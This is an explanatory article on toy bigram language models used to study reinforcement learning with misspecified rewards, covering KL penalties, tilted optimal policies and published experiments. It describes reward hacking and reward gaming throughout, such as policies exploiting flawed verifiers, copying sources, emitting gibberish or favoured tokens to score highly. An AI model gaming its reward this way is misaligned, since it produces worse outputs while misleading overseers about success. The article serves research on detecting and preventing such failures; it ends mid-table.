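# Toy bigram language models as testbeds for reinforcement learning from a misspecified reward

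## What is a bigram language model, and what makes a reward misspecified?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its outputs and making the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models rely on it, but the score, or reward, is usually misspecified, meaning that it doesn't fully match what the designer wants. Training can then raise the score while making the outputs worse for the designer's purpose. Toy bigram language models are among the smallest systems in which researchers can study this problem. A bigram model chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, and with a handful of symbols and short sequences, a researcher can list every possible output and its exact probability. Few published studies use a literal bigram model, and most related work uses somewhat larger models on artificial tasks.

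### Tokens, tables and grammars

Language models read and write tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, while a toy model may have two or three. Given the tokens so far, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens, given the tokens before it.

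A bigram model predicts the next token from the latest token alone. In the standard textbook, *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) build one by counting. In a collection of 9,332 spoken queries about restaurants, the word "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. The probability of the query "i want english food" is the product of five such factors, one for each word and one for stopping after "food", which comes to 0.000031.

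With only two tokens, A and B, the entire model fits in a small table of transition probabilities:

| Previous token | Next token is A | Next token is B |
|---|---|---|
| (start of sequence) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Suppose every sequence has exactly three tokens. There are then eight possible sequences, and ABB, for instance, has probability 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.16. (If lengths could vary, the table would also need a token for "stop"; as Jurafsky and Martin point out, without one the probabilities sum to one separately for each length.)

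A synthetic grammar is a set of rules or transition probabilities that generates the training sequences and is fully known to the experimenter. The table above could serve as one. A bigram model built by counting the token pairs in a few thousand sequences generated from it would come close to the original table. A grammar can also contain rules that relate tokens more than one position apart, such as "the last token must equal the first". A bigram model cannot follow that rule reliably unless its output loses most of its variety.

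### Training on a score

Reinforcement learning starts from a base model, which is the language model before this stage of training. Training changes a copy of this model, called the policy. In general, a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token, so the model itself is the policy. One can also view it as a probability distribution over whole sequences.

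One round of training goes like this. The policy generates a sequence, some procedure assigns it a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that sequences with high reward become more probable. Then the round repeats with the adjusted policy. The simplest algorithm of this type, REINFORCE, climbs the gradient of the expected reward, which is the reward of each sequence weighted by the policy's probability of producing it:

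E[reward] = Σ π(y) · r(y), summed over all sequences y.

Here π(y) is the policy's probability of sequence y, and r(y) is the reward for y. In a bigram model, adjusting the probability of one sequence also changes the probabilities of others. If BBB has a high reward, training raises the probability of B at the start and of B after B. Each row of the table must sum to one, so A becomes less likely at the start and after B, whatever the rest of the sequence is.

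The true reward is the score that expresses what the designer wants. Designers usually can't compute it outside artificial settings, so they train with a proxy reward instead. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lists two common sources of proxies: a model of human preferences fitted to noisy and inconsistent feedback, and a handwritten formula that approximates a complicated goal. Another widespread proxy is a verifier, a program that returns 1 if it accepts an output and 0 if it rejects it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits training with verifiers for much of the recent progress in reasoning models.

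A misspecified reward is a proxy that differs from the true reward on some sequences. The language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a simple one. Each prompt gives a rule for replacing the digits 1 and 2 with pairs of digits, followed by six digits to replace, so the correct answer has twelve digits. The verifier checks only the last two, so it accepts every correct answer but gives the same reward to an answer whose first ten digits are wrong and last two are right.

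The two-token model can have the same flaw. Suppose the designer wants sequences that begin with A and end with B, which are AAB and ABB, but the verifier checks only that the last token is B. The base model in the table produces a wanted sequence 24% of the time and passes the verifier 56% of the time. A policy that always writes ABB and one that always writes BBB would both have a proxy reward of 1, but the true reward would be 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

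In the base model, sequences that open with B end in B 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those that open with A. Training on the proxy reward therefore pushes the policy to open with B more often, which lowers the true reward. Raising the probability of an opening B from 50% to 90%, with the rest of the table unchanged, increases the proxy reward from 0.56 to 0.624 but reduces the true reward from 0.24 to 0.048.

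Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains proxy reward through a flaw in the proxy while true reward stalls or falls. Definitions vary in what they count. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which concerns whether hacking is possible. Two reward functions are "hackable", relative to a set of policies, if they rank some pair of policies in the set in opposite orders. In the paper's example, a robot can clean three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the bedroom and kitchen together, although the owner would prefer the latter. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists.

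The robot in that example follows fixed plans. Skalse and colleagues prove that when all policies that involve chance are also available, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them is constant, meaning it gives every policy the same value. As they acknowledge, this strong result depends on a strict definition, under which a single reversed pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, however unlikely training is to move between the two.

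*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a definition closer to what happens in practice. It defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour, and hacking as optimisation that breaks this correlation and leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. The two-token verifier fits this definition if we apply it to whole sequences. The verifier's verdict has a correlation of about 0.5 with the true reward on the base model's outputs, but only 0.17 after the model shifts towards opening with B. Someone who checked the verifier only on samples from the base model would have had decent reason to trust it.

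### The KL penalty

Since the proxy is most trustworthy near the base model, an obvious precaution is to charge the policy for moving away from it. The usual measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

KL(π‖base) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / base(y) ), summed over all sequences y.

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. For the shift just described, where the first token goes from 50:50 to 90:10, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Because the other rows of the table have not changed, this is also the divergence between the distributions over whole sequences. The value depends on the order of the two distributions, and measured from the base model to the policy it is 0.51 nats.

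Training with a KL penalty then maximises

E[reward] − β · KL(π‖base),

where the number β sets the strength of the penalty. Many formulas are tidier in terms of λ = 1/β, the optimisation pressure. With β = 0.1 the shift towards B is still worthwhile, since 0.624 − 0.037 = 0.587 beats the base model's 0.56. With β = 0.2 it scores 0.550 and no longer pays. A smaller shift does, though: opening with B 70% of the time scores about 0.576. So the stronger penalty shrinks the hack without removing it. Nor does the penalty carry any information about which direction is the bad one, because opening with *A* 90% of the time, which would nearly double the true reward, costs the same 0.37 nats. The policy that maximises this objective exactly is the base model reweighted by exp(λ × reward), known as the tilted distribution.

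The penalty entered large language model training largely through *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019). They credit earlier work on music and dialogue for the idea, and Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, traces the objective back to control theory of the mid-2000s. Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI trained a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue passages of fiction in a given style and to summarise articles. People picked the best of four outputs, a second model learned to predict their choices, and its predictions served as the proxy reward.

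They gave three reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, and it stops the policy from straying into text where the learned reward is no longer valid. In the style tasks, it also keeps the text coherent by holding the policy close to the base model, which was necessary because the human judges rated only style.

A side experiment trained a policy with no KL penalty, using an automatic classifier of positive sentiment as the reward. The policy answered quite different prompts with the same gibberish ("These These These sound flowed instantly"), which the classifier rated as 99.97% positive. Replacing the penalty with a bonus for randomness produced different gibberish with about the same score, so encouraging variety was not enough without also keeping the text close to natural language.

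Two other episodes in the paper show the penalty's limits. In one, a coding error reversed the reward but left the pull towards natural language in place. Overnight, the model learned to answer any prompt, however innocent, with sexually explicit text rather than the gibberish one would normally expect from a reversed reward. In the other, which involved no bug, the summarising models became what the paper calls "smart copiers": on news articles, they copied 98% of their sentences whole from the source. The judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones 84% of the time, perhaps because copying is quick to check and copied sentences are usually accurate. If so, the flaw was in the human judgments, and a policy could exploit it while writing ordinary English.

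The penalty is still common but no longer universal. Dymetman notes that the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 optimises this same objective, but that since 2025 some researchers have argued for dropping the penalty because they think it restricts long chains of reasoning too much.

### A flawed reward or a limited policy

The word "misspecified" has a second use in this literature, which is easy to confuse with the first because both appear in work on KL penalties. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* uses "reward misspecification" to mean the gap between proxy and true reward. In *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026), the fault lies in the set of functions available to the learner, and the reward may be exactly what the designer wants.

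For language models, the set is the policy family, which contains all the distributions that the model's architecture can represent. Dymetman calls a family misspecified if it does not contain the distribution that training aims at. Suppose someone repairs the two-token verifier so that it accepts only AAB and ABB, and suppose the ideal policy writes each of them half the time. No bigram table can represent this policy. To write AAB, the model must follow A with A and then follow A with B, using the same row of the table both times. If A follows A with probability p, the probability of AAB is at most p(1 − p), which never exceeds one quarter. The reward is correct in this example, but the table is too small to represent the ideal policy.

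Dymetman's example has a vocabulary of three tokens, sequences of length three, and a verifier that accepts a sequence when its first and last tokens match. A bigram policy chooses the third token based only on the second, so it cannot reproduce the base model's full range of accepted sequences in their original proportions. The verifier is treated as correct, so any failure in that experiment is not reward hacking in the sense above.

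A richer architecture can fix a misspecified policy family but not a misspecified reward. Under the definition of Skalse and colleagues, enlarging the set of policies can only add opportunities for hacking, because any pair of policies that the true and misspecified rewards rank in opposite orders remains in the larger set. A bigram experiment with a flawed verifier may have both faults, and a low true reward does not by itself show which is responsible. Training the same policy family on the true reward in a second run helps to separate them. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* uses this kind of control with a four-billion-parameter policy, and attributes to the verifier only the true reward that a run loses relative to training on the exact reward.

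## Why use so small a model, and how is the testbed built?

The two-token model has only eight possible outputs, so a reader can calculate its proxy reward, true reward and KL divergence by hand. A large model has far too many outputs for this. With GPT-2's vocabulary, there are about 10⁹⁴ different twenty-token passages, so researchers have to use samples to estimate almost everything they want to know about the policy.

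### What small size buys

The biggest advantage of a toy model is that the experimenter knows the true reward, having written the rule for correct answers, and can apply it to every output. In a large run, developers must pay people to judge outputs or use a second reward model in their place, and either way they score only some of what the policy produces. Studying the training logs more closely doesn't solve this problem. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that when a verifier accepts every correct answer, the complete training record (prompts, samples, verdicts, even gradients) cannot show whether it also accepts wrong ones. The proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one in which every accepted answer is right and one in which some are wrong. Training uses the verifier's verdicts, not the truth, so it produces the same records with the same probabilities in both worlds, and no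 monitor that reads only those records can tell them apart.

A small model also makes it possible to enumerate every output with its probability. Three tokens and three positions give 27 sequences, as in Dymetman's bigram experiment. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) train a small neural network to multiply single digits. The task has 64 prompts and 100 possible two-digit answers, and they compute all 6,400 probabilities at every training step. Enumeration includes rare outputs that sampling can miss. If a policy has begun to exploit a flaw in one output out of a thousand, a batch of 100 samples has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

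Given the list, the KL divergence is a plain sum. A large run has to estimate it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a common method, which takes the log of the policy's probability for each token the policy samples and subtracts the log of the base model's. For the earlier policy, which opens with B 90% of the time instead of 50%, a sampled B gives ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59, and a sampled A gives ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Neither is close to the true divergence of 0.37 nats, and the second is negative, although a KL divergence cannot be. An average over 100 samples will typically be off by about 0.07 nats.

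A literal bigram model doesn't even need the full list. Its divergence from another bigram model splits into one term for each position:

KL(π‖base) = KL(start row) + Σₜ Σₐ P(token t−1 is a) · KL(row a of π ‖ row a of base).

Here t runs from the second position to the last, a runs over the vocabulary, and P is the probability under the policy. With ten tokens and sequences of length 100, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences but only about 10,000 terms in this sum. The same shortcut gives the exact expected reward if the reward is a sum over neighbouring pairs of tokens, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) assume in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*. If the reward rule links distant tokens, the calculation has to keep track of more information.

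A small model also makes exact gradients possible. REINFORCE normally uses a batch of samples to estimate the gradient, which gives the direction to adjust the parameters. When every sequence can be enumerated, a program can compute the gradient exactly by summing over all of them. If training with exact gradients still ends in reward hacking, sampling noise cannot be the cause.

A small model makes it practical to repeat an experiment with many random seeds, which matters because results can vary widely between them. In one condition that Li and colleagues tested, ten runs that differed only in their seed ended with between 2% and 56% of accepted answers wrong, so a study with a single seed could have reported a rate near either extreme. For a 27-sequence bigram model, 300 runs of 1,000 steps each require about eight million sequence evaluations, which a laptop can handle easily. Published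 studies have used few seeds by comparison. Li and colleagues used ten per condition, and some larger designs have used three.

### From grammar to measurements

A designer starts with the grammar: the tokens, the sequence length and the rule that makes a sequence correct. The rule determines whether a bigram policy can write correct sequences and still vary its outputs. A bigram table can produce varied sequences that never contain B twice in a row, but it can reliably match the first and last tokens, as Dymetman's rule requires, only by giving up most of its variety. Li and colleagues use multiplication instead of a grammar. Many of their 100 two-digit strings are not the answer to any prompt, so they can plant these strings as unmistakably wrong answers.

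The designer can write down the base model's probabilities, draw them at random, or train a network on examples. The base model's mistakes matter as much as its skill, because reinforcement learning can only reinforce what the policy already produces. If the base model writes an exploit once in a million attempts, a short training run that relies on sampling will probably never encounter it. To make sure their run would encounter exploits, Li and colleagues made 3% of the training target wrong answers that the verifier would later accept. They also made the network reliable on some prompts and rarely right on others. After training, the base model was right 44% of the time, and on an average prompt 13% of the answers that passed the verifier were wrong.

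Building the flaw into the verifier by hand lets the designer change one property of the flaw and hold the others fixed, a control that experimenters lack when they use an existing verifier. The verifier here accepts the right answer to each prompt plus a set number of wrong strings. Li and colleagues varied how many prompts shared the same wrong string, from one to all 64, without changing the proportion of wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

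The next component is the training algorithm, with its learning rate and its value of β. Li and colleagues ran 400 steps of exact gradient ascent at each of five learning rates. They repeated the experiment with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for large models. GRPO samples several answers to the same prompt and scores each one relative to the group. They chose the learning rate by verifier reward alone, because developers don't have access to the true reward. They took the smallest rate whose verifier reward was within 0.001 of the best.

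Dymetman's experiment is one of the few to go through these steps with a literal bigram policy. Balasundaram and Rameshwar use a Markov chain, in which each state depends only on the previous one, as the base model, but they derive the best distribution under a limit on KL divergence and do not train a policy. The paper they extend, *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024), uses an even simpler base model in which every token is independent of the others. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses path-finding on a graph with a KL penalty. One of its rewards is close to the bigram case because it penalises any step between unconnected nodes, which depends only on pairs of consecutive nodes. Most of the experimental evidence comes from small neural networks that can use the whole preceding sequence.

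The last choice is what to measure. Proxy reward and true reward are the obvious candidates, and KL divergence shows how far the policy has travelled. Entropy measures the variety of the outputs. It equals −Σ π(y) ln π(y), which is zero for a policy that always writes the same sequence and ln 8 = 2.08 nats for one that writes all eight two-token sequences equally often. The rate of exploitation can be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. For the earlier two-token verifier, which overlooks the opening A, the measurements are:

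| Measurement | Base model | Opens with B 90% of the time | Always BBB | Always ABB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.56 | 0.624 | 1 | 1 |
| True reward | 0.24 | 0.048 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong share of accepted outputs | 57% | 92% | 100% | 0% |
| KL from base model (nats) | 0 | 0.37 | 2.53 | 1.83 |
| Entropy (nats) | 1.88 | 1.56 | 0 | 0 |

Entropy distinguishes the last two policies no better than proxy reward does. Their KL divergences differ only because the base model happens to generate ABB twice as often as BBB.

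The rate of exploitation can also mislead. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* points out that the share of accepted answers that are wrong can fall even as accepted wrong answers become more common among all outputs. If accepted wrong answers grow from 10% to 15% of all outputs and correct answers from 10% to 60%, the share drops from 50% to 20%. Pooling prompts can also distort the share. Li and colleagues calculate that the pooled share in their testbed would rise by almost six percentage points even if the mix of right and wrong accepted answers stayed the same on every prompt, because training gives more weight to prompts that the base model usually failed. They avoid this by computing the share for each prompt and then averaging.

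A gap between proxy and true reward doesn't prove that hacking has occurred. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* tracks both rewards through 15 runs with different verifiers. In the hacked runs, the proxy began rising above the true reward in the first steps. Random errors in the verifier made the proxy too low. One model used as a judge gave slightly too high scores throughout, but the policy trained on them earned as much true reward as the control.

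### Kinds of planted flaw

The simplest flaw to add to the reward is a bonus for one token. Suppose the true reward is 1 for AAB and ABB and 0 for everything else, and the proxy adds a bonus b for every B. Then AAB scores 1 + b, ABB scores 1 + 2b, and BBB scores 3b. At b = 0.5, ABB is still the best sequence, but BBB ties with AAB. Once b exceeds 1, BBB beats both correct answers. The designer can therefore increase b gradually to find the point at which training goes wrong.

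An omitted constraint is a part of the rule that the proxy does not check, like the opening A in the table above. This flaw overlaps with having a verifier that accepts wrong answers, since leaving out a check is one way to accept them. The main practical difference is the number of ways to cheat. Li and colleagues planted individual wrong strings, whereas an omitted constraint lets through every sequence that breaks it.

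Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, use a reward that omits a constraint in a much larger, grammar-based design. They study whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new procedures or only strengthens those it already has, rather than reward hacking. Their grammar has 20 letters, each with one to three possible expansions, which are strings of two to six letters. No two letters share an expansion, so every string in the grammar contracts to exactly one letter. In their example grammar, "a" expands to "qs" and "q" to "nd", so "nds" contracts to "qs" and then to "a".

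They trained a 12-layer network from scratch on random chains of such steps. They then gave it expanded words to contract and trained it with GRPO, using a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001) and three seeds. The reward was 1 if the output had the right format and ended on the right letter, whether or not the steps in between followed the grammar. A single illegal step from the starting word to the right letter would therefore also have earned a reward of 1. Since the grammar is known, a program could check every step afterwards.

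The audit found few illegal steps. Many problems were too long to solve one rule at a time within the output limit, and the network learned to merge several legal steps into one valid step. With 16 attempts per problem, it could solve some at the two hardest levels, where the base model had solved none with 1,024. A second network, trained to imitate its own successful outputs, took many more illegal steps. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute the difference to how each method treats failures. GRPO discourages any kind of step that is more common in failed attempts at a problem than in successful ones. Imitation discards the failures and copies each successful attempt whole, including any illegal steps.

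Their later test on Qwen3-4B, a pretrained model with four billion parameters, used Boolean circuits instead of letters. Whenever the GRPO-trained model reached the right final answer, its solution also passed the audit. So an omitted constraint gives a policy the chance to cheat, but the policy does not always learn to do so during training.

### Reward models with flawed or missing data

A designer can also plant a flaw indirectly, by training a reward model on bad data and using it as the proxy. The early experiments of this type, from 2022 and 2024, used models that were small even for their time.

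In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) distinguish three ways a learned reward comes to favour bad text. Annotators may make a systematic mistake, such as marking every long paragraph as persuasive. The data may contain an accidental pattern, for example if every translation that mentions the United Nations happens to be good. Or the data may not cover some kinds of text, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

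To test each cause separately, the researchers turned Sudoku into a writing task. They chose Sudoku because a program can check a finished grid and because accidental patterns are hard to control in real text. A small network received the first 36 to 80 cells of a valid grid, row by row, and wrote the rest. The proxy reward was a classifier's estimate of the probability that the grid was valid.

| Cause | Flaw in the classifier's data | Classifier's test accuracy | After reinforcement learning begins |
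|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic mistake | Of 1,000,000 examples, 500 are invalid grids with the label "valid"; these are the only ones that end in 7 | 99.3% | Reward rises above 0.8; about 85% of outputs end in 7; fewer than 15% are valid |
| Accidental pattern | 99.9% of invalid examples repeat a number in the last nine cells | 99.9% | Outputs without a repeat have an average reward of 0.98, but 92.8% of them are invalid |
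| Missing coverage | Every example ends in 1 | 96.5% | Reward rises above 0.8; fewer than 10% of outputs are valid |

The test accuracies did not reveal the classifiers' flaws, because the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. In the first experiment, the classifier approved all 1,000 invalid grids ending in 7 that Pang and colleagues tested. In the third, it approved one of 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 of 1,000 with other endings. The 500 false labels did little harm when a network just imitated the examples labelled valid, and 74.7% of its outputs were valid. The labels did severe harm only as part of a reward, because reinforcement learning steered the network towards the rare case that the classifier got wrong.

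Something similar happened with real text, where a reward model in effect acquired a bonus token that nobody had planted. In a set of Chinese–English translations, experts had marked 98.3% of the ellipses as free of error, and a reward model trained on their judgments scored "..." close to the maximum. After reinforcement learning, more than three quarters of the translations contained an ellipsis.

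All of these runs included a KL penalty, but for Sudoku, Pang and colleagues chose the β that gave the highest *proxy* reward, to demonstrate the problem. Their results show how bad the damage can get, but give little evidence of how much of it a better β would have prevented. In a separate translation experiment, they found that even a large β did not stop the policy from repeating phrases.

*(N, K)-Puzzle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a testbed for comparing training algorithms on arithmetic. Given N numbers, the model must combine them to reach a target K. For 2, 3, 4, 6 and a target of 24, one solution is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24. The policy was a GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained from scratch until it solved 43.5% of new puzzles of a familiar type. The proxy was a reward model trained on samples from this base model.

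Near the base model, the proxy was almost as good as a perfect judge at picking the best of five sampled answers. Its picks were right 60% of the time, compared with 61.9% for the perfect judge. But with 20 samples on puzzles with a new combination of N and K, its picks were right 12.7% of the time, compared with 26.9% for the perfect judge.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the policy with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that limits the size of each update. Accuracy kept rising with the true reward, but it soon fell to zero with the learned reward when nothing kept the policy near the base model. In the wrong answers they print from that run, the arithmetic is correct but misses the target. One ends at 23 instead of 24 and scores 4.2, while a correct answer to another puzzle scores 6.0. The reward model could still partly distinguish right answers from wrong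 ones, but it gave near misses high scores, and late in training the policy settled on a few such answers.

Zhang and colleagues report that a KL penalty did not solve the problem, because it was either so strong that the policy stopped learning or so weak that performance still dropped. They replaced it with a top-p restriction. At each position, the policy had to choose from the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the base model's probability, and any answer with a token outside that set received a reward of −40. Accuracy then improved for about 2,500 steps before falling below the base model's.

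## Which policy does the KL penalty select, and when does true reward start to fall?

Zhang and colleagues found no β that both let their policy learn and kept it from hacking. There are two possible reasons for a result like that. The training algorithm may have failed to find the policy that maximises the objective, or that policy may itself be bad. In a small model a researcher can tell these apart, because a formula gives the policy that maximises E[reward] − β · KL(π‖base):

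p(y) = base(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) / Z, with λ = 1/β.

This is the tilted distribution. The function r is the reward used in training, flawed or not. Dividing by Z, the sum of base(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) over all sequences, makes the probabilities add up to one.

### Where the formula comes from

The usual derivation, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out in full, treats the probability of each sequence as a separate variable. Raising π(y) slightly changes the objective at the rate

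r(y) − β · (ln(π(y)/base(y)) + 1).

At the maximum this rate must be the same for every sequence. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a sequence with a low rate to one with a high rate would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and rearranging gives

ln π(y) = ln base(y) + λ · r(y) + constant,

and taking exponentials gives the tilted distribution.

Dymetman has a shorter proof, which also shows that there is only one maximum. For any policy π, writing out the divergence from p gives KL(π‖p) = KL(π‖base) − λ · E[r] + ln Z. Multiplying by β and rearranging,

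E[r] − β · KL(π‖base) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π‖p).

The left side is the training objective. On the right, only the last term depends on π, and it is zero only when π equals p. So maximising the penalised reward means bringing π as close to p as the policy family allows, even when the family is too small to contain p.

The identity also shows that p has the lowest possible KL divergence for its expected reward. A policy with the same expected reward and a smaller divergence would score higher on the objective than p, which is impossible.

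*Efficient computation of optimal actions* (Todorov, 2009), a control theory paper, gives an example with a single toss of a fair coin. Heads has a cost of 1 and tails has a cost of 0. The controller may bias the coin, but the KL divergence from the fair coin is added to the cost (β = 1). The optimal probability of heads is 0.27, obtained by tilting the fair coin with a reward of −1 for heads. The total cost is then 0.38, compared with 0.50 for leaving the coin fair and 0.69, all of it KL divergence, for ruling out heads.

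### Equal rewards keep their odds

When we compare two sequences, Z cancels:

p(y)/p(y′) = base(y)/base(y′) · exp(λ · (r(y) − r(y′))).

If the two rewards are equal, the exponential is 1 and the odds are the same as in the base model for any β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that weakening the penalty therefore never raises the odds of an unusual correct answer relative to a common one with the same reward.

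Unequal rewards have the opposite problem, since the odds between two outputs grow exponentially with the difference in their rewards. At β = 0.001, the value that Abdulsalam and colleagues used, a difference of only 0.01 multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore attribute much of the loss of variety in reinforcement learning to the objective itself. Their remedy is to raise the reward for good outputs to which the base model gives low probability, by enough to offset that low probability. In the earlier two-token model, ABB is twice as likely as AAB, so at β = 0.1 a bonus of 0.1 × ln 2 ≈ 0.07 for AAB would make them equally likely under p.

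The odds formula also gives a different result for that model's flawed verifier, which accepts anything ending in B. Of the outputs it accepts from the base model, 57% are wrong. All accepted outputs have a reward of 1, so their odds relative to each other don't change, and 57% of them are still wrong under p at every β. As the accepted share grows from 56% towards 100%, true reward therefore rises from 0.24 towards 0.43. The earlier drop to 0.048 came from changing only the first row of the table, which raises the proxy reward but is far from the optimum.

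True reward can rise and then fall along the path of exact optima only if the proxy takes at least three distinct values. With a verifier that returns only 1 or 0, expected true reward is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the mean true reward among accepted outputs and the mean among rejected ones. Increasing λ only shifts weight toward the accepted outputs, so expected true reward cannot rise and then fall.

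For verifiers, Dymetman also calculates the λ needed to reach a given pass rate. If the base model passes 10% of the time, reaching 90% requires λ = 4.4. If it already passes 50% of the time, λ = 2.2 is enough. The same β can therefore apply much heavier optimization pressure in one experiment than in another.

### Reading the formula as Bayesian inference

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the tilted distribution p as a Bayesian posterior. The base model is the prior, and exp(λ · r(y)) is the evidence that y is the kind of text the designer wants.

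In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With λ = 1, exp(r) is that probability, so a text with a 50% chance of being inoffensive loses half its weight relative to one that is certainly inoffensive, and p is the base model conditioned on inoffensiveness. With λ = 2, the doubtful text keeps only a quarter of its weight, as if two independent judges had to approve it. Raising λ thus counts the same evidence more than once, including any mistakes made by a flawed proxy.

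Korbak and colleagues go further and argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the highest-scoring sequence or sequences, even if the reward is perfect. They also cite methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, and achieve comparable results. They conclude that the divergence, rather than reward maximisation, accounts for the success of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

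The problem has the same solution whether or not it is described in terms of rewards. The argument is more useful for distinguishing the choice of a target distribution from the task of approximating it. A misspecified reward makes the target wrong, and a perfect training algorithm would reproduce that error.

### Computing the optimum one token at a time

The formula gives probabilities for whole sequences, but a language model generates one token at a time. Choosing the next token according to p requires summing the tilted weights of all possible continuations. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that this sum is infeasible to compute for a large model, because the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

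For a bigram base model it is easy, provided the reward is a sum over adjacent pairs of tokens, r(y) = Σₜ g(yₜ₋₁, yₜ). The calculation starts at the end of the sequence and works backwards. Let zₜ(a) be the total tilted weight of everything that can follow token a at position t. Nothing follows the last position T, so the recursion is

z_T(a) = 1,

zₜ₋₁(a) = Σ_b base(b|a) · exp(λ · g(a,b)) · zₜ(b).

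The optimal probability of writing b at position t, after a, is then

pₜ(b|a) = base(b|a) · exp(λ · g(a,b)) · zₜ(b) / zₜ₋₁(a).

We can check this by multiplying the probabilities along a sequence. Each z in a numerator cancels the same z in the next denominator, which leaves base(y) · exp(λ · r(y)) divided by z₀ for the starting token. That z₀ is Z, so the product equals p(y).

Todorov derived the recursion for control problems in which costs depend on single states instead of pairs. He calls z the "desirability" of a state, and it is large when the costs ahead are low. The number of terms to add up grows only linearly with sequence length, as it does for the KL divergence between two bigram models.

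The optimum is again a bigram chain, in which each token depends only on the previous token and the position. Position matters because a token near the end has fewer later tokens to affect. An ordinary bigram model uses the same table at every position, so it usually can't match this chain exactly. If the reward links distant tokens, as Dymetman's matching rule does, even a separate table for each position is not enough.

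### A worked example

This constructed example is small enough to check by hand. The vocabulary has two tokens, G and S, which can be read as a plain sentence and a joke. Each sequence has three tokens, and the model generates the first as if it followed G. The base model writes S with probability 0.2 after G and 0.05 after S, so two jokes in a row are rare.

The designer likes jokes but not back to back. True reward is the number of S tokens minus 2 for each adjacent pair SS. The proxy reward just counts S tokens. SGS has the highest true reward, 2, while SSS has the highest proxy reward, 3, but a true reward of only 3 − 4 = −1.

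The base probabilities come from multiplying along each sequence. SGS, for example, has probability 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.038. Adding up the eight sequences by their number of S tokens gives 0.512 for none, 0.432 for one, 0.0555 for two and 0.0005 for three, so

Z = 0.512 + 0.432e^λ + 0.0555e^(2λ) + 0.0005e^(3λ).

The KL divergence of the tilted distribution from the base model is λ times the expected proxy reward, minus ln Z. At λ = 1 that is 0.961 − 0.745 = 0.216 nats. Enumerating all eight sequences at other values of λ gives:

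| λ | β | Proxy reward | True reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.42 | 1.03 | 0.91 |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 1.64 | 1.05 | 1.40 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 1.84 | 0.99 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2.21 | 0.62 | 3.24 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 2.54 | 0.04 | 4.71 |
| limit | 0 | 3 | −1 | 7.60 |

Proxy reward rises with each row of the table. True reward doubles, peaks at λ ≈ 2.39, drops below the base model's value at λ ≈ 4.2 and ends at −1. Every row shows the exact optimum for its β, so sampling noise, a bad learning rate and a limited policy family did not cause the decline.

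The backward recursion gives the same answers. At λ = 2 it yields z₀ = 6.936 for the starting token, which matches Z from the formula above. The transition probabilities are:

| Probability of writing S | Base model, any position | Optimum, position 1 | Optimum, position 2 | Optimum, position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
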